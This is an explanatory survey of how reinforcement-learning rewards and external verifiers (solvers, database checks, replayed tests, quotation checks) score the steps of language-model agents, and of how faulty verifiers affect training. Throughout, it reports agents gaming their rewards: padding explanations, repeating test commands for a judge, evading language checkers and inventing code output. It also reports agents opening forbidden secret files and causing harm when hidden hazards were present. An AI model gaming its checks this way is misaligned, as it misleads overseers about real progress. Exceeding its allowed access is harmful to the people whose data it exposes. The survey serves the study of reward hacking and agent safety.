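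Credit for progress is also useful only when some attempts get further than others. Li and Shi considered rewarding a software repair agent for the share of failing tests it fixed. Two-thirds of their 48 bugs had only one failing test, so for those bugs the share was identical to the outcome. On the rest, a 30-billion-parameter model fixed no tests in 156 attempts, so the credit would always have been zero. Developers can check for this problem before training by sampling a few attempts. Penalties can be used in more cases early in training, because usually some attempts break a rule and others don't.

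Li and Shi advise against giving credit for signs of good procedure, such as reading a file before writing to it or issuing well-formed proof commands. They found that training tends to over-optimise these proxies once the agent has mastered the task, which limits its final performance. This is probably because the procedural score is the only signal left once every attempt succeeds. On the file-handling tasks, agents gradually padded their episodes with unnecessary compliance steps. Once the agent had learned the rules, phasing out the step rewards protected its final success rate. Credit for closing proof goals didn't need phasing out, because the agent finishes the proof by closing goals.

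Reading before writing was also one of the rules in the simulated system-administration tasks. This rule is part of the true objective if developers want the agent always to read a file before changing it, but it is a proxy if they want only a correct file.

### Harms that no rule catches

Bad moves are easier to detect than progress only when someone has described those moves in advance. Li and Shi wrote their rules by hand, and Shen notes that nobody can list all real requirements.

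Whether an action is harmful may also depend on something the agent hasn't checked. In *SafeTask*, a benchmark from *TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026), carrying out a request directly is usually safe, but a hidden hazard makes it dangerous in about 12% of episodes. The action looks the same in both cases. A rule requiring a check every time would penalise many harmless actions. Dong and colleagues instead penalised actual harm. The table shows how often agents caused harm when the hazard was present.

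| Training | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 84.8% | 78.9% |
| GRPO | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| GRPO, penalty 8 times larger | 94.3% | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 81.6% | 56.9% |

Training with GRPO made every model less safe, and a much larger penalty for harm barely helped. Suppose one of eight attempts causes harm and the other seven earn equal rewards. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the harmful attempt has an advantage of about −2.6 whether the penalty is 10 or 80. When no attempt in a group causes harm, GRPO favours those that skipped the check, because checking slightly lowers the reward. TAP instead gives the lowest-scoring attempts exponentially more weight. Unfinished tasks also score low, so an agent can't avoid a low score by doing nothing. Even with TAP, agents caused harm in more than half of the hazardous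 episodes.

An agent can also reach a forbidden result through permitted steps. *SafetyDrift* (2026) gives the example of reading an internal document that contains credentials and then sending an email. Each action is safe alone, but together they can leak the credentials. *SABER* (2026) tested coding agents and found that sequences of individually plausible actions caused harm at an average rate of 21.0% across models. A rule program that tracks earlier steps can catch some of these sequences, but only if someone has anticipated the combination. Shen's checks, for example, add up resource use across accounts.

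Rules also can't determine which permitted action a user wants. Li and Shi found this in simulated airline customer service, where general procedural rules caused agents to stop taking risky actions. More relevant rules, such as a ban on changing basic-economy bookings, prevented this but didn't beat outcome-only training. The average training reward at the end was 0.35 with those rules and 0.50 with outcome-only training.

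### Penalties that discourage useful attempts

A failed step can help an agent find the right answer. In *ToRL*, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) gave right answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1, and deducted 0.5 from responses whose code didn't run. The penalty didn't improve performance. They suspect it encouraged the model to write overly simple code that was less likely to fail but also less useful.

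*Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) penalised a response only if all its code failed. A deduction of 0.1 raised one model's peak accuracy on AIME 2024 from 37.9% to 43.1%, but a deduction of 0.5 made performance worse. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong tool penalties early in training can teach an agent to avoid tools altogether. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) allows some extra calls before any penalty applies, which leaves room for exploration. For example, a task whose reference solution needs four calls has a budget of six.

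Penalties can also encourage exploration. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter agent on the household tasks in ALFWorld. The agent lost one-fortieth of the reward for success whenever an observation repeated an earlier one. After 100 training steps, repeated observations made up 37.0% of its steps on familiar scenes, compared with 59.3% without the penalty. With the penalty, the agent also visited more locations, found the target object more often and completed more tasks. It received no credit for new observations, so a penalty doesn't always need a matching credit to work.

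Dupty and colleagues argue that their penalty doesn't discourage useful exploration if every failed action returns the same message and leaves the environment unchanged. The bug-fixing agent's task doesn't meet those conditions. If the agent tries a new edit and the same test fails with the same message, the observation repeats, but the agent has still learned that this edit didn't fix the bug.

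## Checking steps with external verifiers

The program that flags a forbidden command and the one that counts open proof goals are both external verifiers. They compute a step's score from the state of the environment, a recorded fact, a rule or a solver's answer, rather than from a learned model's judgment of the agent's text. A score computed this way is *grounded*, and rewording the text doesn't change it. If the bug-fixing agent writes that all its tests pass, a judge that reads the transcript may give it credit, but a program that reruns the tests gets the same result whatever the agent wrote.

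Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, write a grounded score as

$$v = V(c;\, \xi),$$

where $c$ is the item to check, such as a quotation or a sum, and $\xi$ contains the task conditions and records needed to check it. Nothing else about the attempt enters the formula, so the agent can't raise $v$ by adding a more confident explanation.

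The records have to be accurate too. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that a summary in a log can describe work that was never done, and that a saved copy of a web page can confirm an answer that has since become outdated.

In *Signed RL Environments*, Ghosh (2026) protects the record of an agent's actions with a separate process that the agent cannot reach. This process signs each command and network request before it takes effect. The reward depends only on the signed record and the final state of the task's services. It is never based on matching a command's text, because an agent can reword a command without changing what it does, for instance by splitting a file path into two strings. To detect whether the agent opened a forbidden file, the system relies on the operating system's report of file openings.

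Ghosh asked three Claude models to replace a leaked key without opening other services' secrets. In 11 of 24 episodes, the agent searched the whole repository for the leaked key, which opened a forbidden file. A check of the final state would have missed this. When the instructions repeated the rule at that step and explained that filtering a search's output doesn't make the search allowed, the count fell to 0 of 24. The agents had therefore probably misunderstood the rule.

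### Five grades of grounding

External verifiers differ in how much of the judgment about a step they settle without guesswork. From strongest to weakest, the main kinds are:

| Check | What it compares | Example of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | The agent's action with the best actions computed for that situation | A puzzle move lies on a shortest solution |
| State predicate | A stored value with the value the task requires | The shop's database lists the order as placed |
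| Replayed execution | A recorded result with the result of running the same thing again | Tests that passed in the record pass again |
| Matched source passage | Quoted words with the text of the source | The quoted sentence appears on the cited page |
| Expert model | The agent's action with actions proposed by a stronger model | Both look up the same booking |

A solver can determine whether an action was a good choice, at least by the solver's own criterion. A state predicate shows only that a required condition now holds, a replay confirms that a result was real, and a matched passage confirms that some words exist. An expert model may be a better guide to a step's usefulness than a matched passage, but it can make mistakes that no program detects. It also counts as an external verifier only in a loose sense, since its answer comes from a learned model.

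### Scoring moves with a solver

In *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) use solvers to score a language model's moves in three puzzle games. Their method, VPR, is easiest to follow in Sokoban, where a player pushes boxes around a small room until each one is on a target, and a box pushed into the wrong corner can't be moved out.

A breadth-first search finds the smallest number of moves, $D(s)$, that solves the puzzle from position $s$. The *oracle action set* contains every legal move that brings the solution one move closer:

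$$\mathcal{A}(s) = \{a : D(s') = D(s) - 1\},$$

where $s'$ is the position after move $a$. A move in this set scores +1, any other legal move scores 0, and an illegal or unreadable answer scores −1. If several moves are equally good, they all score +1.

The model gives four answers at the same position, and the algorithm subtracts their mean score from each answer's score. Suppose the shortest solution is 12 moves away.

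| Answer | Moves left afterwards | Score | Score minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 11 | +1 | +0.75 |
| Left | 11 | +1 | +0.75 |
| Right | 13 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Unreadable | – | −1 | −1.25 |

Training rescales these differences across the whole batch and updates the model on all four answers. The game then continues with one of the two top-scoring moves, chosen at random, and the model gives four new answers at the next position. If all four answers have the same score, the algorithm skips them.

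The four answers start from the same position, so their scores differ only because of the move chosen. In the airline experiments of Modecrua and colleagues, the algorithm instead compared steps at the same turn of different conversations, where the agents might have faced different situations.

An agent could exploit these scores if training added them up. Stepping away from the solution scores 0 and stepping back scores +1, so each round trip earns 1. In a game of 36 moves, a direct 12-move solution earns 12, while an agent that first spends 24 moves stepping back and forth earns 24. VPR avoids this by crediting each move only with its own score, so stepping away gets no credit for the +1 that follows. Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy, but Yuan and colleagues do not claim that their rewards do so in general.

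The other games need different solvers. The Sudoku solver has the unique solution and gives priority to cells that only one digit can fill or, if there are none, to cells with the fewest options. The Minesweeper solver counts every arrangement of mines consistent with the visible numbers, which gives the exact probability of a mine in each cell. It gives priority to moves that are certain to be correct or, if there are none, to the guess with the lowest risk.

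Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on each game separately. They compared VPR with outcome-only GRPO and with VinePPO, which estimates the value of each position by letting the model continue from it several times. The table shows the share of games solved without the solver's help.

| Training | Sokoban | Sudoku | Minesweeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| VinePPO | 6.8% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
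| Outcome-only GRPO | 12.2% | 29.0% | 4.2% |
| VPR | 28.4% | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| The solver itself | 100% | 100% | 78.6% |

These are large gains, but the games suit the method. The model initially succeeds in only 0.2% of Minesweeper attempts, so in about 98% of groups of eight, all the attempts fail and outcome-only GRPO gets no signal. GRPO and VPR each generated 256 answers at the first move of every update, but the researchers didn't match the total computation after that. The reported variation comes from repeated tests of one trained model per method, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

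The solver also helped by steering the training games towards good positions. In Sokoban, a version without the four-answer groups or the steering still solved 22.6% of games, so most of the gain over GRPO seems to come from the scores. Accurate scores mattered too, since success fell to 14.6% when the researchers randomly swapped 20% of the +1 and 0 labels.

A developer with a solver could instead train the model to copy the solver's moves, but Yuan and colleagues didn't test this. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, their update initially goes in the same direction as training the model to imitate its own solver-approved moves. Their results are therefore evidence that solver scores work better than outcome rewards, but not that they work better than demonstrations.

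A language model that plays Sokoban worse than a search program has little use, so the training's practical value depends on transfer to other tasks. A base model trained on mathematics and all three games completed 16.1% of household tasks in ALFWorld, compared with 11.0% when the games had outcome rewards and 11.6% without the games. On WebShop, it earned more partial credit but bought exactly the right product in only 1.3% of attempts.

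### An expert model in place of a solver

Customer service has no solver, so Yuan and colleagues used a stronger language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, as the expert on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The expert had access to information hidden from the agent, including the customer's scenario, the evaluation criteria and the reference solution, and proposed three actions at each point in a conversation. The agent's action scored +1 if it matched one of the three, 0 if it was valid but different, and −1 if it was invalid.

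| Tasks | No reinforcement learning | Outcome-only GRPO | Expert as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, held out | 26.1% | 34.8% | 46.4% |
| Retail, held out | 41.5% | 43.4% | 55.3% |
| Telecom, not used in training | 20.2% | 13.5% | 22.5% |

The airline gap over GRPO is 8 of 69 attempts, and the retail gap is 19 of 159. The retail result is therefore stronger evidence, although both results come from a single trained model per method. Part of the gain may come from the expert's greater skill. Without a comparison in which the agent imitates the expert, nobody can tell how much the scoring method adds.

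These scores are also only partly grounded in exact checks. A program puts tool calls in a standard form and checks whether they match exactly, but another language model classifies whether two messages to the customer mean the same thing. An agent could therefore learn wording that this model wrongly marks as equivalent.

### Checking quotations, sums and test runs

Xu and colleagues' plug-and-play verifier extracts small items from an attempt and checks each one against a record, which doesn't require a solver. It checks quotations for web-style questions, replays test runs for code, repeats the agent's crops for images, and checks sums for mathematics. Each check returns a score for the step that produced the item. Training needs only these scores and the step numbers, so developers can swap verifiers without changing the training algorithm.

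In one example, the agent must name a 2014 animated film that features a song by the singer Leah McFall. Its first search finds a page about the song, with a sentence saying that the song featured in *The Book of Life*. The agent then searches for that film and attaches a certificate with the page's identifier, the quoted sentence and the film's title. The verifier confirms that the sentence appears on the page and that the title in the certificate matches the search. When the agent submits its answer, the verifier runs similar checks on a final certificate.

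The reward for step $t$ of an attempt with $T$ steps is

$$r_t = w\,\mathbf{1}\{t = T\}\,E + (1-w)\,p_t,$$

where $E$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, $p_t$ is the verified score of the step, and $w$ sets the balance between them. The verified scores of an attempt add up to at most 1, so an agent can't keep earning reward by adding more correct sums or quotations. Training uses only the final answer for the first 50 updates. After that, it draws a new $w$ between 0 and 1 for each group of attempts.

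The researchers compared several rewards on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia page. Human annotators have marked the sentences that support each answer, so the researchers could compare the rewards with near-ideal evidence checks.

| Reward used to train Qwen3.5-4B | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No training | 46.78% |
| Annotated evidence only | 47.27% |
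| Final answer only | 57.73% |
| Final answer and a language-model judge | 58.28% |
| Final answer and the plug-and-play verifier | 60.18% |
| Final answer and annotated evidence | 61.40% |

The verifier's gain of 2.45 points amounts to about 180 of the 7,405 test questions, which is too many to be explained by the choice of questions. Each figure seems to come from a single training run, but a lucky run is a less likely explanation because the verifier also gained 2.5 points with PPO and 3.5 points with a larger model.

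Rewarding an agent only for finding the right evidence, and not for answering correctly, barely improved on no training, even with human annotations. An agent can apparently learn to find the supporting sentences without getting better at combining them. The judge did slightly better than the verifier on visual mathematics problems (35.20% against 34.54%). Xu and colleagues suggest this is because their checks confirm where an image crop came from but not whether the agent understood it.

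### Reading progress from a database

For tasks on websites, the best record of progress is often the database behind the pages. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built 500 artificial websites and translated each task into conditions on the site's database and the session. For the task of buying a wireless mouse for under \$30, the conditions are that the agent has visited the right product, the price is within the limit, the right item is in the cart, the checkout form is valid and the order has been placed.

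The unrepaired version of this website shows why the source of the score matters. Its "Add to cart" button changed the visible page but never updated the cart in the database. A judge looking at the page could have credited the agent with adding the mouse, even though the agent could not have ordered it. The researchers repaired such faults before training.

Progress $\Psi(s)$ is the weighted share of conditions that hold in state $s$. With the weights used in training, the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

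$$r = \mathbf{1}\{\text{task complete}\} + 0.5\,\big(\Psi(s') - \Psi(s)\big) - 0.2\,\varepsilon - 0.01,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is 1 if the website rejects an update to its database. With five equally weighted conditions, putting the mouse in the cart earns 0.1 before the step cost, and taking it out loses 0.1. Training discounts later rewards by 1% per step, which would leave a profit of 0.001 per round trip, but the step cost of 0.01 more than cancels it.

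The agent keeps its progress reward when an attempt ends, so the guarantee of potential-based shaping doesn't apply. Ignoring step costs, an agent earns 1.5 for completing an order and 0.4 for stopping just before placing it. Always stopping there therefore earns more on average than a policy that completes fewer than about 27% of orders and makes no progress in the rest.

The policy in these experiments was a small network of under 10 million parameters, not a large language model. On websites it hadn't seen, it completed 58.7% of tasks with the progress reward and 42.6% without it, averaged over three training runs. On WebShop, it scored 43.8% with the reward and 37.2% without it.

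Even a database can be unreliable if it is updated incorrectly. During one agent's training, a language model proposed updates to a website's database, and a program rejected those that broke the website's rules. Without this validation, the share of updates that left the database in an invalid state rose from 2.8% to 14.3%, and the agent's success rate fell to 48.1%.

### Three levels of reward for software agents

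Tests can check the outcome of software work, but much of what comes before can't be checked with a simple database condition. *Lean4AgenticRL* combines rewards for the outcome, each stage of the work and each tool call. The agent first explores the task and writes a plan, with stages such as reproducing the bug, fixing it and checking the fix. A language model translates the plan into Lean, a proof language, and gives each stage a condition that must hold at its end. Another language-model call assigns the agent's steps to these stages. Programs check the conditions they can decide, and a language-model judge checks the rest.

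Each step then gets a score that depends on the outcome of the attempt and the verdict on its stage.

| | Stage met its condition | Stage didn't meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempt | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Failed attempt | −0.8 | −1.2 |

The stage verdict can't make a step in a failed attempt score higher than one in a successful attempt. Training uses the verdicts only when all attempts in a group fail or at least 75% succeed, since outcomes provide little signal in those groups. But when all attempts fail, the verdicts determine most of what the agent learns, because dividing by the standard deviation once again magnifies a small gap in scores. If half the steps score −0.8 and half −1.2, their advantages are +1 and −1.

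The agent exploited the judge in this part of the system. Some plans require repeated attempts to fix a fault and test the result, so an agent could satisfy the judge by running the same test command several times without changing anything. The researchers therefore added symbolic checks that can lower each tool call's score but not raise it. A flagged call scores −1, or keeps its score if that was already −1.2. The checks flag the third identical command in a row, commands that do nothing, scripts that only print fixed text, steps without any action, and commands repeated within a stage when nothing has changed in between.

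After 30 training steps with these checks, a 9-billion-parameter model solved 56.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and almost never repeated commands in the flagged way. In a separate 30-step run without them, the model solved 49.4% and repeated commands 66.8% more often than before training.

The checks depend on the text of commands, a dependence Ghosh avoids. They first put commands in a standard form, but an agent might still evade the checks by adding a harmless option to each repeated command. The researchers didn't report any such evasion.

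A full training run raised a 27-billion-parameter model from 69.6% to 77.3% on TerminalBench-2.1. This compares the trained model with the untrained one, so it combines the effect of the three rewards with the effect of more training. Shorter runs on the 9-billion-parameter model are a fairer test. The model trained with outcome-only GRPO improved on software tasks for about 15 steps and then fell back to roughly its starting level, while the model trained with the three-level reward kept improving for all 30 steps.

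### What a passed check establishes

Xu and colleagues state that a passed check establishes only the property that its rule tests. In their example, the task is to add up the tenth terms of all sequences of whole numbers that start at 4, rise by a fixed amount and include both 24 and 34. The fixed amount must divide 20 and 30, so it can be 1, 2, 5 or 10, and the answer is $4 \times 4 + 9 \times 18 = 178$.

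Suppose an agent overlooks the number 10 in a problem and writes $1 + 2 + 5 = 8$, then $3 \times 4 + 9 \times 8 = 84$. Both equations are correct, so every arithmetic check passes, but the answer is wrong. An agent could also pass by writing correct equations that are irrelevant to the problem. If the weights make the process score equal the share of checked equations that are correct, "2 + 2 = 4" alone would earn full marks.

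A real quotation may not support the agent's answer. If the film agent had chosen the wrong film and quoted a sentence that merely contained its title, both checks would still pass, because the sentence would appear on the page and the title would match the answer. Even the correct certificate covers only part of the question, since the quoted sentence doesn't mention the year or that the film is animated. Ma and colleagues' Proof-of-Use goes further by altering the evidence to see whether the agent's verdict on it changes.

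Replaying a test run confirms that the record is accurate, but the tests may not cover the fault. Database conditions can also miss faults. An order can meet all five conditions for the mouse and also contain a keyboard the user didn't want, unless another condition rules it out.

An exact solver can also fail to reward a good step. In Sudoku, a correct digit scores 0 if it goes in a cell the solver doesn't currently select. If another answer in the group scores +1 and none scores −1, the group's mean is above 0, so training makes the correct digit less likely. In Minesweeper, the solver picks the guess least likely to hit a mine, but a slightly riskier guess may reveal more and give a better chance of clearing the board. Using an expert model makes this problem worse, because three sampled actions can't cover every reasonable way to help a customer. The score of 0 also groups together very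 different steps, such as a harmless detour in Sokoban and a push that makes the puzzle impossible to solve.

Formal language doesn't remove these gaps. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, language models write the conditions, divide the attempt into stages and judge many of the results before Lean combines them. Another model reviewed this work and found errors in 8.0% of the conditions, 6.2% of the step assignments and 4.8% of the stage verdicts.

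The conditions can be incomplete even when every verdict on them is correct. In one TerminalBench task, the agent must write text-replacement rules that generate all legal chess moves. After 80 training steps, the agent passed five of six stages, including its own final verification, but failed the task because its rules allowed castling out of check. The rules met the plan's condition for castling, which required only that the squares between king and rook be empty and that castling rights remain.

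### Measuring hacking separately from performance

An agent can get better at its task while also learning to exploit its reward. In *Lean4AgenticRL*'s run without tool-call checks, the model learned to repeat commands for the judge, yet its success rate rose from 44.0% to 49.4% during training. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have counted that run as an improvement.

This is one of the few experiments with external verifiers that count an exploit directly. The count covers the same patterns that the checks penalise, so the penalty itself partly explains why repeated commands nearly disappeared. The 6.6-point difference in solved bugs is better evidence that the checks redirected the agent towards useful work.

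Zhang and colleagues also tested their progress score by measuring how often attempts by partly trained agents failed despite scoring above 0.8. This happened much less often when the score was based on database conditions than when it came from a reward for visible activity or a language-model judge. The judge scored attempts too high when a page looked right but hidden database fields were wrong.

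The comparison favours the database conditions because the researchers derived them from the same definition of success that they used to judge the attempts. The researchers also compared the three scores only on existing attempts. They would have had to train a separate agent on each score to find out which one leads to the most hacking when used as a reward.

In their main experiments, Yuan and colleagues and Xu and colleagues measure only performance. Their agents may well exploit their rewards less than agents trained on a judge's scores, but higher success rates don't establish that. A simple test for the plug-and-play verifier would be to measure the share of wrong answers that pass every check, before and after training. If that share rose, the agent would be learning to produce certificates and sums that satisfy the verifier but don't help answer the question.

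The true reward for an individual attempt is unavailable, as *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) points out, so researchers usually have to infer hacking from later evaluations. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants known shortcuts in command-line tasks so that a program can flag each use with certainty. In earlier work on text games, one such shortcut was a hidden file containing the solution. This method gives an exact count of how often the planted shortcuts are used, but it does not cover other shortcuts.

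## When the verifier is itself wrong

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* measures how a verifier's errors affect training, using a task small enough for a program to compute the true reward of every attempt. The researchers trained a language model on rewards from a series of deliberately faulty verifiers and recorded both the verifier's reward and the true reward throughout.

### A task with a computable true reward

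The model has to explain why a security gate allowed or blocked an agent's tool call. A gate applies an ordered list of rules to ten features of the call, such as the tool, the user's role and the contents of the message. These features can combine in 124,416 ways, so a program can list the gate's decision for every combination.

A set of features is *sufficient* if fixing them guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. A *minimal sufficient reason* is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. Suppose a gate blocks any call in which an unauthenticated intern sends credentials, and no other rule applies. The minimal sufficient reason for blocking such a call is the intern role, the missing authentication and the credentials.

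The model writes a few sentences of explanation, and a program lists the features they cite. Precision $P$ is the share of cited features that appear in any minimal sufficient reason. Recall $R$ is the largest share of a single minimal sufficient reason that the explanation covers. The true reward is

$$r^* = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

minus penalties for excessive length and for naming the wrong decision. An explanation that cites exactly the three features earns 1. If it cites the same three and five irrelevant ones, its precision is 0.375 and it earns 0.55.

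This reward depends on both a decision and the reasons for it, so it is similar to a reward for one step of an agent's work. But each attempt is a single short text, so the experiment can't show how errors build up over a long trajectory.

### Selection error and the signed gap

Each faulty verifier changes one part of the exact calculation. The *sufficiency* verifier, for example, fixes the cited features, varies the others and measures how often the decision stays the same. It doesn't penalise citing irrelevant features. In the blocked-call example, suppose that fixing two of the three relevant features preserves the decision in 70% of cases.

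| Explanation | True reward | Sufficiency score | Score minus true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites the three relevant features | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Cites two of them | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| Cites all three and five irrelevant ones | 0.55 | 1.00 | +0.45 |

*Selection error* is the probability that a verifier gives the higher score to the worse of two attempts, with a tie counting as half an error. The table contains three pairs. The verifier correctly ranks the exact explanation above the partial one, for an error of 0. It scores the exact and padded explanations equally, for an error of 0.5, and wrongly ranks the padded one above the partial one, for an error of 1. The selection error is therefore $1.5/3 = 0.5$, the same as choosing at random.

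The *signed gap* is the average of the verifier's score minus the true reward, here about +0.12. A verifier is *optimistic* if its signed gap is positive and *pessimistic* if it is negative. The signed gap can differ greatly from the selection error. For example, a verifier that adds 0.2 to every true reward has a signed gap of +0.2 but no selection error. Group-relative training subtracts the group's mean score, so the extra 0.2 cancels, but ranking errors remain.

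Before any training, the researchers ran an audit that requires no policy model. They tested each verifier on six kinds of constructed explanations, including faithful, partial and padded ones. They controlled which features each explanation cited, so they could compute its true reward exactly.

### Training on faulty verifiers

The policy was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a true reward of 0.731 on gates outside its training set. The researchers trained it for 150 steps on each verifier. Where the table gives two final rewards, they come from two runs.

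| Verifier | Selection error | Signed gap | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only (checks the decision word) | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Noise, 5% per feature | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% per feature | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% per feature | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
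| One gate rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Similar features merged | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

Training on the exact reward raised the average true reward to 0.871. With the sufficiency verifier, the policy learned to pad its explanations by citing more features. The number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in the first run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. In the first run, the verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667. The explanations became slightly shorter in words, so a check on length would have missed the padding. Training with the recall-only verifier also led to padding, and the final verifier score was 0.974 while the true reward was 0.692.

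The outcome-only verifier failed for a different reason. In nearly every group, all the attempts named the right decision and scored 1, so 137 of the 150 steps gave no training signal. The true reward ended close to where it started.

The noisy verifiers randomly flipped whether each feature counted as cited. At error rates of 15% and 30%, the true reward ended below its starting value, although the paper describes noise as diluting the signal. With ten features, a 15% error rate per feature produces at least one error in about 80% of attempts ($1 - 0.85^{10}$).

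Verifiers that got most rankings right did little harm, even when their scores were far off. The verifier with a missing rule scored explanations more than 0.3 too low by the end of training, yet the policy trained with it did about as well as one trained with the exact reward.

The language-model judge replaced the program that lists cited features. At first it scored the policy's explanations 0.884 on average, though their true reward was 0.731, and the researchers informally expected the policy to exploit it. But the judge's selection error was low, and the policy ended level with the exact-reward runs. This was a single run with one judge, so it doesn't establish that judges are safe in general. Whether a verifier scores too high or too low can also depend on the texts used to measure it, since the same judge scored slightly too low in the audit.

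### How selection error relates to damage

The researchers define *damage* as the average true reward of the exact-reward runs minus that of the run in question. They found that, in their original experiments,

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u,$$

where $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of training steps that provided a signal. The constant $\beta$ was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. In the first sufficiency run, $s = 0.209$ and $u = 0.547$, so the formula gives 0.207. The actual damage was 0.204. For the outcome-only verifier, the formula gives 0.071, less than half the actual 0.158.

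Of the 0.204 in damage, only 0.064 is a fall below the starting model. The other 0.140 is the missed gain that the exact reward would have produced.

In these experiments, optimistic errors did more damage per useful update, but not clearly more per run. The 15% noise verifier had nearly the same selection error as the sufficiency verifier (0.193 compared with 0.204) and did nearly the same damage (0.223 compared with 0.232). The formula gives optimistic verifiers a larger constant because their runs had a signal on only about half the steps.

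The researchers repeated the experiments with different software, two base models and several training settings.

| Measure | Original | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from the sufficiency verifier | 0.218 on average | 0.017 to 0.096 |
| Extra features cited, compared with the exact-reward run | 4.3 | 0.8 to 2.2 |
| $\beta$ for optimistic verifiers | 1.81 | 0.565 |
| $\beta$ for pessimistic verifiers | 0.77 | 0.175 |

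The direction of the effect replicated. In all ten comparisons, the sufficiency verifier did some damage and padding increased. The damage exceeded two standard errors in seven of them. Optimistic verifiers again had the larger constant, though the 95% interval for the ratio of the constants is 1.0 to 10.5. Here the damage per run also differed. It was 0.083 and 0.093 for the sufficiency verifier, compared with 0.018 and 0.012 for 15% noise.

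The size of the damage did not replicate. The researchers found that the number of trainable parameters, the numerical precision and the length of training did not explain the difference. The policy's starting ability did affect whether hacking appeared. The sufficiency verifier did damage of only 0.017 with a weak version of the Phi-3.5-mini model, but 0.087 after more initial training on worked examples. Extending the weak version's reinforcement learning to 300 steps, in a test outside the ten comparisons, gave −0.011. Developers can therefore use the relation to compare verifiers, but not to predict how much performance they will lose.

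### Random noise and repeatable errors

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, though they are more cautious in the text than in the title. They trained models to write short Python programs, and the reward was the fraction of three tests that a program passed. In their main experiment, they sometimes reversed every test result for a whole group of attempts.

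Reversing the results turns each reward $r_i$ into $1 - r_i$, which reverses every advantage in the group. If this happens with probability $p$, the expected advantage is

$$(1-p)A_i + p(-A_i) = (1-2p)A_i.$$

At $p = 0.2$, the average update still points in the right direction, but at 60% of its usual strength. Measured average scores stayed within one percentage point of noise-free training at noise rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. At 20%, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

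They also replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. Each result comes from one run, but the contrast with the noise experiment is large. Plesner and colleagues say that their controlled noise doesn't model persistent blind spots.

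In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) study persistent verifier errors. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, which a program can check exactly, and built specific errors into the checker. With an accurate checker, success rose from about 20% to 90%.

| Error in the checker | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Flips some verdicts at random | Slower, with a similar final result |
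| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower, with a similar final result |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Much slower |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Stalls below the best result |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stalls below the best result |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Collapses to almost no right answers |

The models could learn to get around false rejections. When the checker rejected English, the Qwen model switched to Chinese, while the OLMo model added repetitive English words that caused errors in the language detector. With false acceptances, almost every attempt soon scored 1, so training no longer rewarded improvement.

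"Certainly" and "python" had different effects because of the behaviour that came with each word. A model that began with "Certainly" still did the sum properly. A model that mentioned Python tended to write code and invent its output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage* of a pattern $t$,

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y),$$

where $S_t$ is the set of attempts that contain the pattern and $A^*$ is the advantage computed from the true reward. Suppose two of four attempts are right. Without dividing by the standard deviation, right answers have an advantage of +0.5 and wrong ones −0.5. If both right answers contain "Certainly", its conditional advantage is +0.5. If both wrong ones contain "python", its conditional advantage is −0.5. In tests with many three-token patterns, common patterns with negative values led to collapse, while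 rare ones usually died out.

A lower error rate in the checker didn't guarantee better training. Training stalled when the checker accepted answers within a margin on either side of the right one. When it accepted them on one side only, it made fewer errors at the start, but training went worse, apparently because the model learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

These results are compatible with those of Plesner and colleagues, who redrew their noise at random each time, so no behaviour could trigger it reliably. In the arithmetic experiment, the checker's errors depended on what the model wrote, so training could make them more frequent. The noise rates also aren't directly comparable, because 15% noise per feature in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* affected most attempts.

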